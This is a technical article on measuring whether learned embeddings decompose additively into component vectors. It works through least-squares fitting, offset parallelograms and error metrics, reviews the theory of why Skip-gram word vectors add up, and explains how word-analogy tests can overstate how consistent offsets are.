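# Measuring whether embeddings are sums of component vectors: word offsets, tree reconstruction error and tensor product approximations

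## What it means for a vector to be a sum of parts

An embedding is the vector, a list of numbers, that a machine-learning model assigns to an input such as a word, a sentence or an image. *Compositional Fusion of Signals in Data Embedding* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a mapping from the items of a set to points in a space. A model usually learns this mapping from data, such as which words occur near each other in text or how viewers rate films. Similar items tend to be mapped to nearby points, and search engines and recommender systems rely on that. Nobody assigns meanings to the individual numbers in an embedding, such as the 768 that BERT, a language model from 2018, produces for a sentence.

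Many inputs have parts that a person can name, called attributes. A picture shows a red square, a sentence has a subject and a verb, and a film viewer has an age. Each attribute has values, such as red or blue for colour. The additive model is the hypothesis that an embedding equals the sum of one component vector for each attribute value of the input, plus a residual, which is the remainder. If the hypothesis holds with small residuals, the embedding of a red square is roughly a vector for red plus a vector for square, and the embedding of a red circle includes the same vector for red.

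There is no prior reason to expect a modern network's vectors to be sums of parts. As *Linear Spaces of Meanings* (Trager, Perera and colleagues, 2023) points out, a text encoder processes all the words of a string jointly, so the vector for the whole string need not be simply related to its words. The meaning of some phrases, such as "hot dog", is plainly not the sum of the meanings of their words. A plain sum also ignores word order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" get the same vector unless the attributes record each word's position.

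People want to know whether the model holds for two main reasons, and the first is interpretation. If an embedding splits into named parts, a person can inspect what it contains, including information that nobody intended it to contain. Guo and colleagues trained embeddings of film viewers on ratings alone and found that the embeddings decomposed into vectors for gender and age. Trager and colleagues studied CLIP, a model that embeds images and captions in a shared space, and called the component vectors "ideal words". In the phrase "green house", the second word changes the sense of the first. The ideal word for "green", averaged over several objects, keeps the plain colour sense. When an image generator received the sum of the vectors for "green" and "house", it drew green-coloured houses.

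The other reason is prediction. MIT-States, a data set of photographs that Trager and colleagues used, has 28,175 possible adjective-noun pairs built from only 360 words. No training set covers all such pairs well, but if embeddings are sums, 360 component vectors are enough to represent them all. Classifying the photographs with sums of ideal words gave the right pair 11.5% of the time, compared with 7.7% using the embedding of each full caption. On a second data set, of shoes, the sums did slightly worse than the full captions (10.8% compared with 12.4%). Accuracy was low in all four cases, but using sums reduced it only slightly or not at all.

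### The model as a matrix equation

Take four pictures and suppose that a model gives each of them a vector of just two numbers: red square (4, 1), red circle (4, 3), blue square (0, 1) and blue circle (0, 5). The additive model for all four at once is a single equation, $AX = U$:

$$
\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1&0&1&0\\1&0&0&1\\0&1&1&0\\0&1&0&1\end{pmatrix}}_{A}\;
\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}x_{\text{red}}\\x_{\text{blue}}\\x_{\text{square}}\\x_{\text{circle}}\end{pmatrix}}_{X}
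=
\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}4&1\\4&3\\0&1\\0&5\end{pmatrix}}_{U}
$$

The attribute matrix $A$ consists of zeros and ones, with a row for each input and a column for each attribute value. The rows of $U$ are the known embeddings, and the rows of $X$ are the unknown component vectors. *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings* (Guo, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses the same form for sentences, words and user profiles, changing only the attributes.

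No $X$ satisfies all four rows here, so the method uses ordinary least squares, which minimizes the total squared length of the residuals, $\|U - AX\|^2$. The textbook solution, $X = (A^\top A)^{-1}A^\top U$, fails on this matrix because $A^\top A$ has no inverse. The red and blue columns add up to a column of ones, and so do the square and circle columns, which makes one of the four columns redundant. The same happens on every complete grid of combinations. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) proves that for $k$ attributes with $n$ values each, the $kn$ columns have rank only $1 + k(n-1)$. Guo, Xue and colleagues instead use the pseudo-inverse, which exists for any matrix and gives the smallest of the equally good solutions.

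The redundancy means that we can add (10, 0) to the vectors for red and blue, and subtract it from the vectors for square and circle, without changing any sum. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh show that on a complete grid of exactly additive embeddings, the component vectors can differ only by shifts of this kind. The vector for red therefore has no meaning on its own. In the example, the pseudo-inverse gives (3, 0.75), and another solution would give a different vector, but the difference between red and blue is (4, −1) in all of them. To make the component vectors unique, we can treat the mean of all the embeddings as a separate term and require the vectors of each attribute to sum to zero. Each component vector then describes a value relative to its alternatives, such as red as opposed to blue.

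### Fitting by averaging

Trager and colleagues prove that on a complete grid the least-squares solution requires no matrix inversion. The vector for each attribute value is the average of all the embeddings that have that value, minus the overall mean. This works because every shape occurs equally often among the red pictures, so the centred shape vectors cancel in the average over red pictures.

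In the example the overall mean is (2, 2.5). The red pictures average (4, 2), which makes the centred vector for red (2, −0.5), and blue gets the opposite, (−2, 0.5). Squares average (2, 1), so square is (0, −1.5) and circle is (0, 1.5). The prediction for a red square is the mean plus red plus square, (4, 0.5). (Adding the two raw averages would give (6, 3), because each of them already contains the mean.)

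| Input | Embedding | Additive fit | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | (4, 1) | (4, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) |
| Red circle | (4, 3) | (4, 3.5) | (0, −0.5) |
| Blue square | (0, 1) | (0, 1.5) | (0, −0.5) |
| Blue circle | (0, 5) | (0, 4.5) | (0, 0.5) |

Each residual has length 0.5.

Averaging gives wrong results when cells of the grid are empty. Without the blue circle, the only circle left is red, so the average over circles includes part of the effect of red. The averages then predict about (1.3, 2.3) for the missing picture, while least squares on the same three embeddings gives (0, 3). Real collections of sentences or photographs rarely fill the grid, so the attribute matrix is safer for them.

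### The parallelogram condition

An offset is the difference between two embeddings. If the additive model holds without residuals, the offset from blue square to red square is $x_{\text{red}} - x_{\text{blue}}$, because the vector for square cancels. The offset from blue circle to red circle is the same, because the vector for circle cancels. These equal offsets form opposite sides of a parallelogram whose corners are the four embeddings.

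Trager and colleagues also prove the converse, that the embeddings are exactly additive if no offset depends on the attribute values its two inputs share. Changing one attribute at a time leads from any input to any other. Each change adds an offset that depends only on the old and new values of that attribute, so the final embedding is the starting embedding plus one term per attribute. To show that the whole grid is additive, it is therefore enough to check that every 2-by-2 block forms a parallelogram, where a block is two values of one attribute crossed with two values of another while everything else stays fixed.

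The example fails the check. Going from blue to red is an offset of (4, 0) for squares and (4, −2) for circles. Statisticians call the discrepancy an interaction:

$$u_{\text{red square}} - u_{\text{red circle}} - u_{\text{blue square}} + u_{\text{blue circle}} = (0, 2).$$

Least squares spreads this vector evenly over the four corners, with alternating signs, so each residual in the table is a quarter of it.

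Exact additivity is a demanding condition because it restricts the embeddings to at most $1 + \sum_i (n_i - 1)$ dimensions, where $n_i$ is the number of values of attribute $i$. Six attributes with ten values each make a million combinations, whose embeddings would all have to lie in a 55-dimensional subspace, however many coordinates each one has. Vectors without special structure do not meet this condition, and trained embeddings meet it only approximately, so in practice we need to measure how large the residuals are.

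### Predicting a combination left out

The residuals in the table flatter the model a little, because the blue circle helped to determine the component vectors that then reproduced it. A stricter test treats it as a held-out combination: fit the component vectors on the other three pictures, then predict the fourth. The prediction completes the parallelogram:

$$u_{\text{blue square}} + u_{\text{red circle}} - u_{\text{red square}} = (0,1) + (4,3) - (4,1) = (0, 3).$$

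The actual embedding is (0, 5), so the error is 2, which is the full length of the interaction and four times the fitted residual. The fit to the three remaining pictures has no residual, but this is not evidence that the embeddings are sums of parts, because any three embeddings can be three corners of a parallelogram.

The factor of four arises because the grid is small. A standard result for least squares is that, on a complete grid, the held-out error equals the fitted residual divided by $1 - r/N$, where $r$ is the rank of the attribute matrix and $N$ is the number of combinations. Here the divisor is $1 - 3/4 = 1/4$. On a 10-by-10 grid, the rank is 19, so the held-out error is only 23% larger than the fitted residual. The distinction between the two errors matters most in studies that fit few combinations with many attributes.

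The remaining combinations also have to connect the attributes. If they were only a red square and a blue circle, no method could separate the effect of colour from the effect of shape.

### Four measures of the error

Researchers score such predictions in four ways, and each leaves something out. Here $u$ is an actual embedding and $\hat u$ is the predicted one.

Least squares minimises the squared distance, $\|\hat u - u\|^2$, which Guo, Xue and colleagues call the L2 loss. For the held-out blue circle it is 4. This value depends on the scale of the embeddings. Multiplying them all by ten makes it a hundred times larger, although the geometry is the same, so squared distances from different models cannot be compared directly.

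Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between $\hat u$ and $u$, so it does not depend on their lengths. The prediction (0, 3) and the embedding (0, 5) point the same way, so their cosine is 1. The measure also depends on where the origin lies. The embeddings of red square and blue circle, which share no attribute value, have a cosine of 0.24. Adding (100, 100) to all four embeddings raises it to 0.999. Many networks produce embeddings with a large common part like this, and a high cosine may be due to that part alone. For an untrained BERT, Guo and colleagues measured a cosine of 0.988 with both the correct attributes and shuffled ones.

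R² is the share of the variance of the embeddings that the additive model accounts for:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum \|u - \hat u\|^2}{\sum \|u - \bar u\|^2},$$

with $\bar u$ the mean embedding. In the example the squared residuals sum to 1 and the squared distances from the mean to 27, so R² is 1 − 1/27, about 0.96 (though even random vectors would earn a fair score on a grid this small). R² cures both defects just described, since it depends neither on overall scale nor on the origin. Its own weakness is that it pools all directions, and directions with a large spread dominate. Stretch the horizontal axis tenfold and R² rises to 0.999 while the interaction remains exactly (0, 2). For this reason Uselis and colleagues whiten the embeddings first in their 2026 work on image encoders, which means rescaling them so that every direction has the same variance.

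Retrieval accuracy measures whether the actual embedding is the candidate nearest to the prediction. Hits@5 is looser and accepts any of the nearest five. All four fitted vectors in the table pass. The held-out prediction (0, 3) has a cosine of 1 but lies at distance 2 from both the blue circle and the blue square, so choosing between them would be a guess. Retrieval accuracy is unaffected by the size of an error as long as no other candidate lies closer. It also depends on how many candidates there are and how close together they are, so success among four pictures means much less than success among thousands.

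A low score on any of the four can have more than one cause. The embeddings may combine their parts by some rule other than addition, or the attribute matrix may leave out a part that matters. Guo and colleagues mention sentences in which the name of a theatre also reveals its location, so two attributes in the table are not separate. Inputs with the same attribute values also still have different embeddings, and the additive model cannot account for those differences. Some studies average the embeddings for each combination of attribute values before fitting, which removes that part of the residual and raises the score.

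### Additivity and decodability

Additivity is often confused with a weaker property, decodability. An attribute is decodable if a simple classifier, usually a linear one called a probe, can predict its value from the embedding. In the example both attributes are perfectly decodable, because the picture is red if the first number exceeds 2 and shows a circle if the second number exceeds 2. If the blue circle moves from (0, 5) to (0, 50), both rules still work, since they depend only on which side of a boundary each embedding lies. But additivity constrains how far apart the embeddings are, so R² falls to 0.69 and the held-out prediction misses by 47.

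An embedding can also be an exact sum of its parts without the parts being decodable from it. Suppose each embedding is a single number, with red and square each contributing 1 and blue and circle each contributing 0. The sums are exact and R² is 1, but a red circle and a blue square both get the number 1, so no decoder can distinguish them.

Measurements of the two properties can also differ. In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) rebuilt the embedding of each two-object picture as a sum of two object vectors obtained by averaging. For an image network with random weights, the sums reached an R² of about 0.5 and retrieved the right picture 25% of the time. Probes still identified the objects from the sums with 90% accuracy, so the probe results alone would have made the reconstruction seem nearly complete.

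Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, measured both properties in image networks trained from scratch to name two attributes of a picture, varying the share of attribute combinations that occurred in training. With between a quarter and three quarters of the combinations, probes could read both attributes almost perfectly, while the networks' own accuracy on unseen combinations was 60 to 80%. R² rose above 0.8 only when training covered more than three quarters of the combinations, and accuracy on unseen combinations then passed 90% on most of the data sets. The accuracies are somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the best version of each network by its score on the test pictures. The experiment alone also cannot show that additivity caused the better generalisation, because all the measures improved together as the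 training data grew more diverse.

A proof in the same paper gives some reason to think that additivity helps. If two attributes have $n$ values each, the embeddings are exactly additive and the component vectors are as independent as the redundancy allows, then a classifier trained on just two combinations for each value can classify all the others correctly. For ten colours and ten shapes, that is 20 combinations out of 100. Decodability does not guarantee this, because a probe that works on the combinations it was fitted to may put its boundary in the wrong place for the rest.

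## Why Skip-gram word vectors add up, and when they do not

Skip-gram, a 2013 method in the widely used word2vec software package, learns word vectors from raw text. It is one of the few embedding methods for which researchers have proved conditions under which its vectors add up. The component vectors here represent words rather than attributes such as colour or shape. The hypothesis is that the vector for "king", for example, is close to the sum of the vectors for "man" and "royal".

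The method moves a window along the text and learns to predict, from each word, the words around it. Every word $c$ has two vectors. Its input vector $u_c$ applies when $c$ is the given word, and its output vector $v_c$ applies when $c$ is a neighbour to be predicted. The probability that word $w$ occurs near $c$ is

$$p(w\mid c) = \frac{\exp(u_c\cdot v_w)}{Z_c},$$

where the dot product $u_c\cdot v_w$ multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results, and $Z_c$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Training adjusts all the vectors until the neighbours that actually occur in the text become as probable as possible. Most users then keep the input vectors and discard the output vectors.

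In *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013), Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues trained Skip-gram on news articles and found that the sum of two word vectors is often near the vector of a word that combines their meanings. The nearest vector to "Vietnam" plus "capital" was "Hanoi", and the nearest to "Czech" plus "currency" was "koruna". For "Russian" plus "river", the nearest was "Moscow", with "Volga River" second. The paper lists five such sums and gives no success rate, so it doesn't show how common the effect is.

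Mikolov and colleagues explain why Skip-gram vectors add up by noting that adding vectors multiplies probabilities, because $\exp((u_1+u_2)\cdot v_w) = \exp(u_1\cdot v_w)\exp(u_2\cdot v_w)$. A word whose input vector was $u_1+u_2$ would therefore have neighbours with probabilities proportional to $p(w\mid c_1)\,p(w\mid c_2)$. They compare this to a logical AND, since a neighbour gets a high probability only if both words make it likely. However, the argument does not show that the neighbours of a word meaning "capital of Vietnam" would be distributed this way.

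### Paraphrases and the frequency factor

Gittens, Achlioptas and Mahoney (2017), in *Skip-Gram*, closed this gap by defining what it is for one word to mean the same as several. Let $C = \{c_1,\dots,c_m\}$ be a set of words and $p(w\mid C)$ the probability of finding $w$ near all of them. Ideally a word $c$ with the same meaning would satisfy $p(w\mid c) = p(w\mid C)$ for every $w$. No real word does so exactly, so the paraphrase of $C$ is the one that minimizes the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence

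$$D = \sum_w p(w\mid C)\,\log\frac{p(w\mid C)}{p(w\mid c)}.$$

This is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. It is zero only if the distributions are identical, and it is large if words that are common near $C$ are improbable given $c$.

The theorems rest on two assumptions. A1 is the Skip-gram formula for $p(w\mid c)$ given above. A2 states how the set's distribution depends on those of its members:

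$$p(w\mid C) = \frac{p(w)^{1-m}}{Z_C}\prod_{i=1}^m p(w\mid c_i).$$

Here $p(w)$ is the overall frequency of $w$, and $Z_C$ again makes the probabilities sum to one. Gittens and colleagues derive A2, for sets with no more words than the window has on each side, from Skip-gram's assumption that the neighbours of a word are independent once the word is known. Under that assumption, $p(C\mid w)$ is the product of the $p(c_i\mid w)$, so Bayes' rule gives $p(w\mid C) \propto p(w)\prod p(c_i\mid w)$. Bayes' rule also gives $p(c_i\mid w) = p(w\mid c_i)\,p(c_i)/p(w)$. Substituting this into the first expression divides the leading $p(w)$ by $p(w)$ $m$ times, which leaves $p(w)^{1-m}$.

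The factor corrects for double counting. Each $p(w\mid c_i)$ already reflects how common $w$ is in general, so a product of $m$ of them includes the general frequency $m$ times. Suppose "the" makes up 5% of all words and 5% of the neighbours of both "Vietnam" and "capital", while "Hanoi" makes up 0.001% of all words, 0.2% of the neighbours of "Vietnam" and 0.05% of the neighbours of "capital". The plain product makes "the" 2,500 times as likely as "Hanoi" near the pair. When $m=2$, the factor divides the product by $p(w)$, which makes "Hanoi" twice as likely as "the".

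### The two theorems

Theorem 1 finds the best paraphrase without any assumption about frequencies. Let the paraphrase have an unknown input vector $u$, which may be any vector and need not belong to an existing word. Minimizing $D$ is the same as maximizing $\sum_w p(w\mid C)\,(u\cdot v_w - \log Z(u))$. This function is concave, so its maximum lies where its derivative is zero:

$$\sum_w p(w\mid c)\,v_w = \sum_w p(w\mid C)\,v_w.$$

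The average output vector of the words near the paraphrase must equal the average output vector of the words near the set. The unknown $u$ appears in the exponentials on the left side of the equation, so it generally has no formula, and finding it requires solving a system of non-linear equations over the whole vocabulary. The composition function, which combines the vectors of the parts into the vector of the whole, is therefore generally not addition.

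Theorem 2 adds the assumption that all words are equally frequent. Putting A1 into A2 gives

$$p(w\mid C) \propto p(w)^{1-m}\exp(u_C\cdot v_w),\qquad u_C = u_1+\dots+u_m.$$

If the vocabulary has $|V|$ words and each has frequency $1/|V|$, the factor equals $|V|^{m-1}$ for every $w$. This constant cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to one, leaving exactly the distribution that A1 assigns to a word with input vector $u_C$. The divergence is therefore zero, and the paraphrase is the sum of the input vectors.

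When word frequencies are unequal, the factor varies from word to word. It gives a neighbour $w$ the weight $1/p(w)^{m-1}$, which favours rare words, more strongly for larger sets. The average on the right-hand side of Theorem 1 therefore moves towards the output vectors of rare words, and the paraphrase generally moves away from the sum.

Both theorems apply only to input vectors. Gittens and colleagues call these "context" vectors, a name that most later papers give to the output vectors. The vector that the theorems produce rarely matches the vector of a real word, so in practice people choose the word whose vector has the smallest angle to it. This works well in experiments, but it is not the same as the KL criterion.

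### How unequal real frequencies are

Word frequencies approximately follow Zipf's law, under which the $i$-th most common word has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. In a vocabulary of 100,000 words that followed the law exactly, the most common word would be 100,000 times as frequent as the rarest. The factor for a pair of words would then vary 100,000-fold across the vocabulary, but Theorem 2 requires it to be constant.

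Gittens and colleagues concede that uniform word frequencies are unrealistic, but cite a result from Mikolov and colleagues as support. Mikolov's group randomly deleted occurrences of common words before training. They kept each occurrence of a word with frequency $f$ above a threshold $t$ with probability $\sqrt{t/f}$, so if two words were both above the threshold and one was 100 times as common as the other, it became only 10 times as common. This raised accuracy on analogies between phrases from 19% to 47% with one training method and from 27% to 42% with another. On analogies between single words, accuracy rose from 47% to 55% with the first method and stayed at 61% with the second. The gains are consistent with the theorem, but they are for analogies, and Mikolov's paper has no comparable figures for sums.

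### Negative sampling and pointwise mutual information

The version of Skip-gram in common use does not satisfy A1. Computing $Z_c$ takes a sum over the whole vocabulary, so Mikolov's group introduced a shortcut called negative sampling, which trains the vectors to tell each real neighbour from $k$ randomly drawn words. Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg showed in 2014 that, if the random words follow their frequencies in the text, the best possible vectors satisfy

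$$u_c\cdot v_w = \mathrm{PMI}(w,c) - \log k,\qquad \mathrm{PMI}(w,c) = \log\frac{p(w,c)}{p(w)\,p(c)}.$$

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance. *Analogies Explained* (Allen and Hospedales, 2019) gives this mismatch as one reason the theorem of Gittens and colleagues does not fit word2vec.

The mismatch makes addition easier to justify. Rewriting the identity as $p(w\mid c) = k\,p(w)\exp(u_c\cdot v_w)$ puts the frequency outside the exponential. Substituting this into A2 gives $p(w\mid C)\propto p(w)\exp(u_C\cdot v_w)$, which has the same form as the distribution for a single word. The uneven frequencies cancel, and the only remaining problem is constants such as $\log k$. In practice the cancellation is incomplete, because Mikolov's group drew the random words in proportion to $p(w)^{3/4}$. The dot product still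 contains a quarter of $\log p(w)$, compared with all of it in the original formula.

Allen and Hospedales write the remaining errors out. Let $\mathrm{PMI}_*$ be the list of a word's PMI values with every possible neighbour, and $\mathrm{PMI}_i$ the same list for the $i$-th member of a set $W$. Then

$$\mathrm{PMI}_* = \sum_i \mathrm{PMI}_i + \rho + \sigma - \tau.$$

The paraphrase error $\rho$ compares the neighbours of the single word with the neighbours of the set. The term $\sigma$ measures how much the set's members depend on each other near a given neighbour, and $\tau$ measures how much they do so overall. The equation is an identity, so it holds for any word and any set whose probabilities are above zero, even when the errors are large. It carries over to the embeddings if compressing the long PMI lists into short vectors roughly preserves sums.

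*Paraphrases do not explain word analogies* (Fournier and Dunbar, 2021) measured the paraphrase errors in word analogies. On the paraphrase account, "king" − "man" + "woman" gives "queen" because the pair "king, woman" has nearly the same neighbours as the pair "man, queen". In a text of 100 million characters, only 16% of the pairs needed for a standard set of analogies occurred within the same five-word window, yet word vectors trained on that text with the same window still solved analogies at the expected rate. For the pairs that did occur, Fournier and Dunbar ranked all pairs of the ten thousand most common words by paraphrase error, and the correct partner typically ranked millions of places down. The text is small, so the estimates for rare pairs are noisy and the true errors may be smaller. Even so, the vectors cannot have learned these relations from pairs that never occurred together,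 and a small paraphrase error does not seem to be why analogies work.

### Centring by frequency

Equal frequencies are sufficient for addition but not necessary, even in the original Skip-gram. The frequency factor can be moved into the exponent, as $\exp(u_C\cdot v_w - (m-1)\log p(w))$. Suppose that $\log p(w)$ happens to equal $b\cdot v_w$ plus a constant, for some fixed vector $b$. The paraphrase is then $u_C-(m-1)b$, which can be rearranged as

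$$u - b = (u_1 - b) + \dots + (u_m - b).$$

The vectors add up exactly once they are measured from $b$ instead of from the origin.

A candidate for $b$ comes from Naito, Yokoi and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Additive Compositionality*. They subtract from every vector the mean of all the vectors, weighted by word frequency, so that "the" counts for thousands of times as much as "Hanoi". They prove that for vectors from negative sampling, and also for GloVe, a related method that fits word vectors to the logarithms of co-occurrence counts,

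$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,c) = \tilde u_w\cdot\tilde v_c + \bar\epsilon - \epsilon_w - \epsilon_c,$$

where a tilde marks a centred vector, $\epsilon_w$ is the KL divergence between the general word distribution and the distribution near $w$, and $\bar\epsilon$ is the average of these divergences. Centring removes $\log k$, the effect of the $3/4$ power and GloVe's extra constants, because each of them depends on at most one of the two words. The same averaging applied to the original Skip-gram shows that $\log p(w)$ equals $\bar u\cdot v_w + \epsilon_w$ plus a constant, where $\bar u$ is the weighted mean input vector. So $b$ is approximately $\bar u$, provided that $\epsilon_w$ does not vary much between words.

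Naito and colleagues prove that the error terms are negligible if every PMI value is close to zero, but they acknowledge that real text does not strictly meet this condition. Pairs such as a country and its capital have high PMI, and these are the pairs people most want to add.

*Zipfian Whitening* (2024) explains that subtracting a mean dominated by common words removes more of their signal from each vector, which leaves rare words with more influence. The factor $p(w)^{1-m}$ has an effect in the same direction.

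The paper's best-known result, a 3.5-fold improvement, applies to one method and one measure. Naito's group joined phrases such as "card game" into single tokens, so that each phrase got its own vector, and used only phrases that human raters had judged to be compositional. For each phrase, they ranked the vectors in the vocabulary by closeness to the sum of the two word vectors and checked where the phrase's own vector fell. For GloVe, frequency-weighted centring raised the share of phrases ranked in the top 100 by a factor of 3.5. For Skip-gram, it raised the share ranked in the top 10 by a reported factor of 1.7.

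A second test used sums of single words, such as "Thailand" plus "capital" for "Bangkok". The score is the mean reciprocal rank, the average of one divided by the rank of the right word, so a perfect method scores 1.

| Vectors | Original | Plain mean subtracted | Frequency-weighted mean subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip-gram | 0.028 | 0.072 | 0.071 |
| GloVe | 0.067 | 0.065 | 0.078 |
| BERT, first layer | 0.036 | 0.044 | 0.062 |

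For Skip-gram, subtracting a mean more than doubled the score, but weighting the mean by frequency made no difference. The lack of difference is plausible if negative sampling has already removed most of the frequency effect. All the scores are low, however, since ranking the right answer 14th every time would give 0.071.

Frequency weights did help Skip-gram on a third task, in which the researchers summed the word vectors in each sentence and compared the similarity of the sums with human ratings of sentence similarity. On the 2016 test, the weights raised the correlation from 0.55 to 0.65, while the plain mean left it at 0.55. This task measures how useful the sums are. It doesn't measure a residual, because it has no separate sentence vector to compare them with.

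### Proofs that do not assume equal frequencies

Tian, Okazaki and Inui (2015), in *The Mechanism of Additive Composition*, had already taken Zipf's law as an assumption. Their vectors come directly from counts: each coordinate is a function, such as the logarithm, of how often one particular word occurs near the target. They compare the vector of a two-word phrase, built from the contexts of the phrase itself, with the average of its two word vectors. Let $\pi_t$ be the share of occurrences of the second word that are not next to the first, and $\pi_s$ the reverse. With vectors scaled to length 1, they prove that for an unlimited amount of text the distance is at most

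$$\sqrt{\tfrac12\left(\pi_s^2+\pi_t^2+\pi_s\pi_t\right)}.$$

The reasoning is that the contexts of "tax" and "rate" both include those of "tax rate", so averaging the two words' vectors strengthens these shared contexts, while the others partly cancel. The bound on the distance between this average and the phrase's vector is 0 if the two words occur only together and rises to 1.22 if they almost never do. The average of two unrelated vectors is also 1.22 from a third unrelated vector. A phrase that accounts for a tenth of the uses of each of its words has a bound of 1.10, so the guarantee is weak for most ordinary phrases. Tian and colleagues nevertheless report that the bound is tight on real text.

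Their result concerns the average of the word vectors, while Allen and Hospedales, whose error terms are small when the words are independent, consider the sum. This explains why the two results appear to conflict. "Hong" and "Kong" occur in nearly the same contexts as "Hong Kong", so all three vectors almost coincide. The average of the two word vectors is therefore close to the phrase vector, but their sum is about twice as long. Cosine similarity would not show this difference because it ignores length.

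Proofs about analogies do not need to assume that all words are equally frequent, because any fixed vector added to every word cancels out in "king" − "man" + "woman", except for one copy that "queen" also contains. *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2018) proves that if negative sampling reproduces the PMI values exactly and the output vectors span the whole space, the pairs (king, queen) and (man, woman) have the same offset precisely when $p(w\mid\text{king})/p(w\mid\text{queen})$ equals $p(w\mid\text{man})/p(w\mid\text{woman})$ for every word $w$. Analogy tests check whether real word pairs share an offset.

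Ethayarajh and colleagues also show that, under stronger conditions, the squared length of a word's vector grows as the word becomes rarer, in proportion to $-\log p(w)$ plus a constant. The sum of "the" and "apple" therefore lies closer to "apple", so addition gives less weight to the more common word. They could not test this directly, since the sum is not a word with counts of its own. The result also requires each word's input and output vectors to be proportional, with the same positive constant for all words, which is doubtful. Allen and Hospedales show that the two vectors cannot be equal, because the table of PMI values for typical texts has negative eigenvalues, which equal vectors could not produce. The same argument rules out proportional vectors, so the result can hold only approximately.

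In *Additive Compositionality of Word Vectors*, Seonwoo and colleagues (2019) also replaced the assumption of a uniform distribution with weaker conditions, and designed a new embedding model to satisfy them. Their proof therefore justifies addition in that model, not in standard Skip-gram.

*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) gives the theory closest to the additive model of named attributes. It describes each word by a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or not and feminine or not, and assumes that each attribute affects co-occurrence independently. The ratio $p(w,c)/(p(w)p(c))$ is then a product with one factor per attribute, so its logarithm, the PMI, is a sum with one term per attribute. Embeddings built from the PMI are therefore exactly a constant vector plus one component vector per attribute. The theory allows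 words to differ in frequency, because the attributes need not be evenly split.

The logarithm is essential to this result. Embeddings built from the ratio itself also contain products of attributes, and these spoil the analogies as the number of dimensions grows. On Wikipedia text with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, Korchinski and colleagues found that embeddings from the logarithm did better on 19,544 standard analogies than embeddings from the ratio. The result still depends mainly on the assumption that the attributes are independent, which makes the PMI additive before any embedding is fitted.

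### Other kinds of model

All these proofs depend on features that many newer models lack. In Skip-gram and GloVe, each word has one fixed vector, and the dot products of these vectors approximate logarithms of co-occurrence statistics. A transformer such as BERT gives a word a different vector in each sentence, and its layers process all the words together non-linearly. The proofs do not show whether a transformer's vectors add up, because their conditions are sufficient but mostly not necessary.

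Naito and colleagues extend their argument to BERT only in a special case, a single-layer model that predicts a missing word from just one other word, which is effectively Skip-gram. In the real model, their centring improved sums of first-layer vectors, as in the table above. With final-layer vectors, the effect on sentence similarity was small. The correlation rose by 0.025 to 0.036 on four of the five test sets and fell from 0.350 to 0.334 on the fifth. The additivity of transformer vectors therefore has to be measured directly, by predicting the vectors of phrases from those of their words.

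## Testing whether word pairs share an offset

If word vectors are sums of parts, word pairs with the same relation should have the same offset, so king − man + woman should equal queen. Tomas Mikolov, Wen-tau Yih and Geoffrey Zweig turned this prediction into a test in 2013, and it became a standard way to score word embeddings.

Each question has the form $a : a^* :: b : b^*$, for example man : woman :: king : queen, and the method has to find the fourth word. Using the same letters for the vectors, the method adds the first pair's offset to $b$ and picks the word with the smallest angle to the result:

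$$\hat b = \arg\max_{x\notin\{a,\,a^*,\,b\}} \cos(x,\; b + a^* - a).$$

The score is the share of questions for which $\hat b$ is the expected word. The original set has 19,544 questions in 14 categories, such as capitals, currencies and plurals. The Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), from 2016, is harder. It has 40 relations with 50 word pairs each, and the relations are split equally among inflections (student : students), derivations (bake : baker), encyclopedic facts (Athens : Greece) and lexicographic relations such as synonyms (sofa : couch). A random guess from a vocabulary of hundreds of thousands of words is almost never right, so even moderate accuracy looked like evidence of equal offsets.

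### How unequal offsets can pass

The rule excludes the three question words as answers and gives higher scores to words close to $b$, so it can give the correct answer even when the offsets have nothing in common. Let "debug" be (0, 10), "debugging" (1, 10), "scream" (10, 0) and "screaming" (10, 1). The offsets, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are perpendicular. Adding the first to "scream" gives (11, 0), which points in the same direction as "scream". Since "scream" is excluded, the answer is the next nearest word, "screaming", with a cosine of 0.995. Subtracting the offset instead gives (9, 0) and the same correct answer.

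Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, separate the two influences. With $o_a = a^*-a$ and $o_b = b^*-b$, the similarity of the right answer to the landing point is proportional to

$$b\cdot b^* \;+\; o_a\cdot o_b \;+\; o_a\cdot b.$$

The first term measures how close the two words of the second pair are. The second term measures how well the offsets agree, which is what the test is meant to detect. The third term does not depend on the answer. For word2vec vectors tested on BATS, the first term was much larger than the other two.

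The same algebra shows why the rule has to exclude $b$. For word vectors of length 1, the right answer $b^*$ scores higher than $b$ only if $o_a\cdot o_b > 1-\cos(b,b^*)$. The squared length of $o_b$ is $2(1-\cos(b,b^*))$, so if the two offsets are equally long, the cosine between them must exceed 1/2. Fournier and colleagues found that offsets have similar lengths, but their average cosine was only about 0.3 even for inflections, so without the exclusion the rule should usually return $b$.

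Linzen (2016) had already observed this in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*. He trained Skip-gram vectors on Wikipedia and web text and ran the original question set without excluding any words. The method returned $b$ in 93% of cases and $a^*$ in another 5%.

Linzen then restored the exclusion and compared the method with controls that use only part of the question. With a window of five words, the full method averaged 60% accuracy. Ignoring $a$ and taking the word nearest to $a^*+b$ gave 31%, and taking the nearest neighbour of $b$ gave 24%. On plurals, the nearest neighbour was right 70% of the time, and subtracting the offset instead of adding it gave 45%. Plural questions therefore mostly measure whether a plural lies near its singular.

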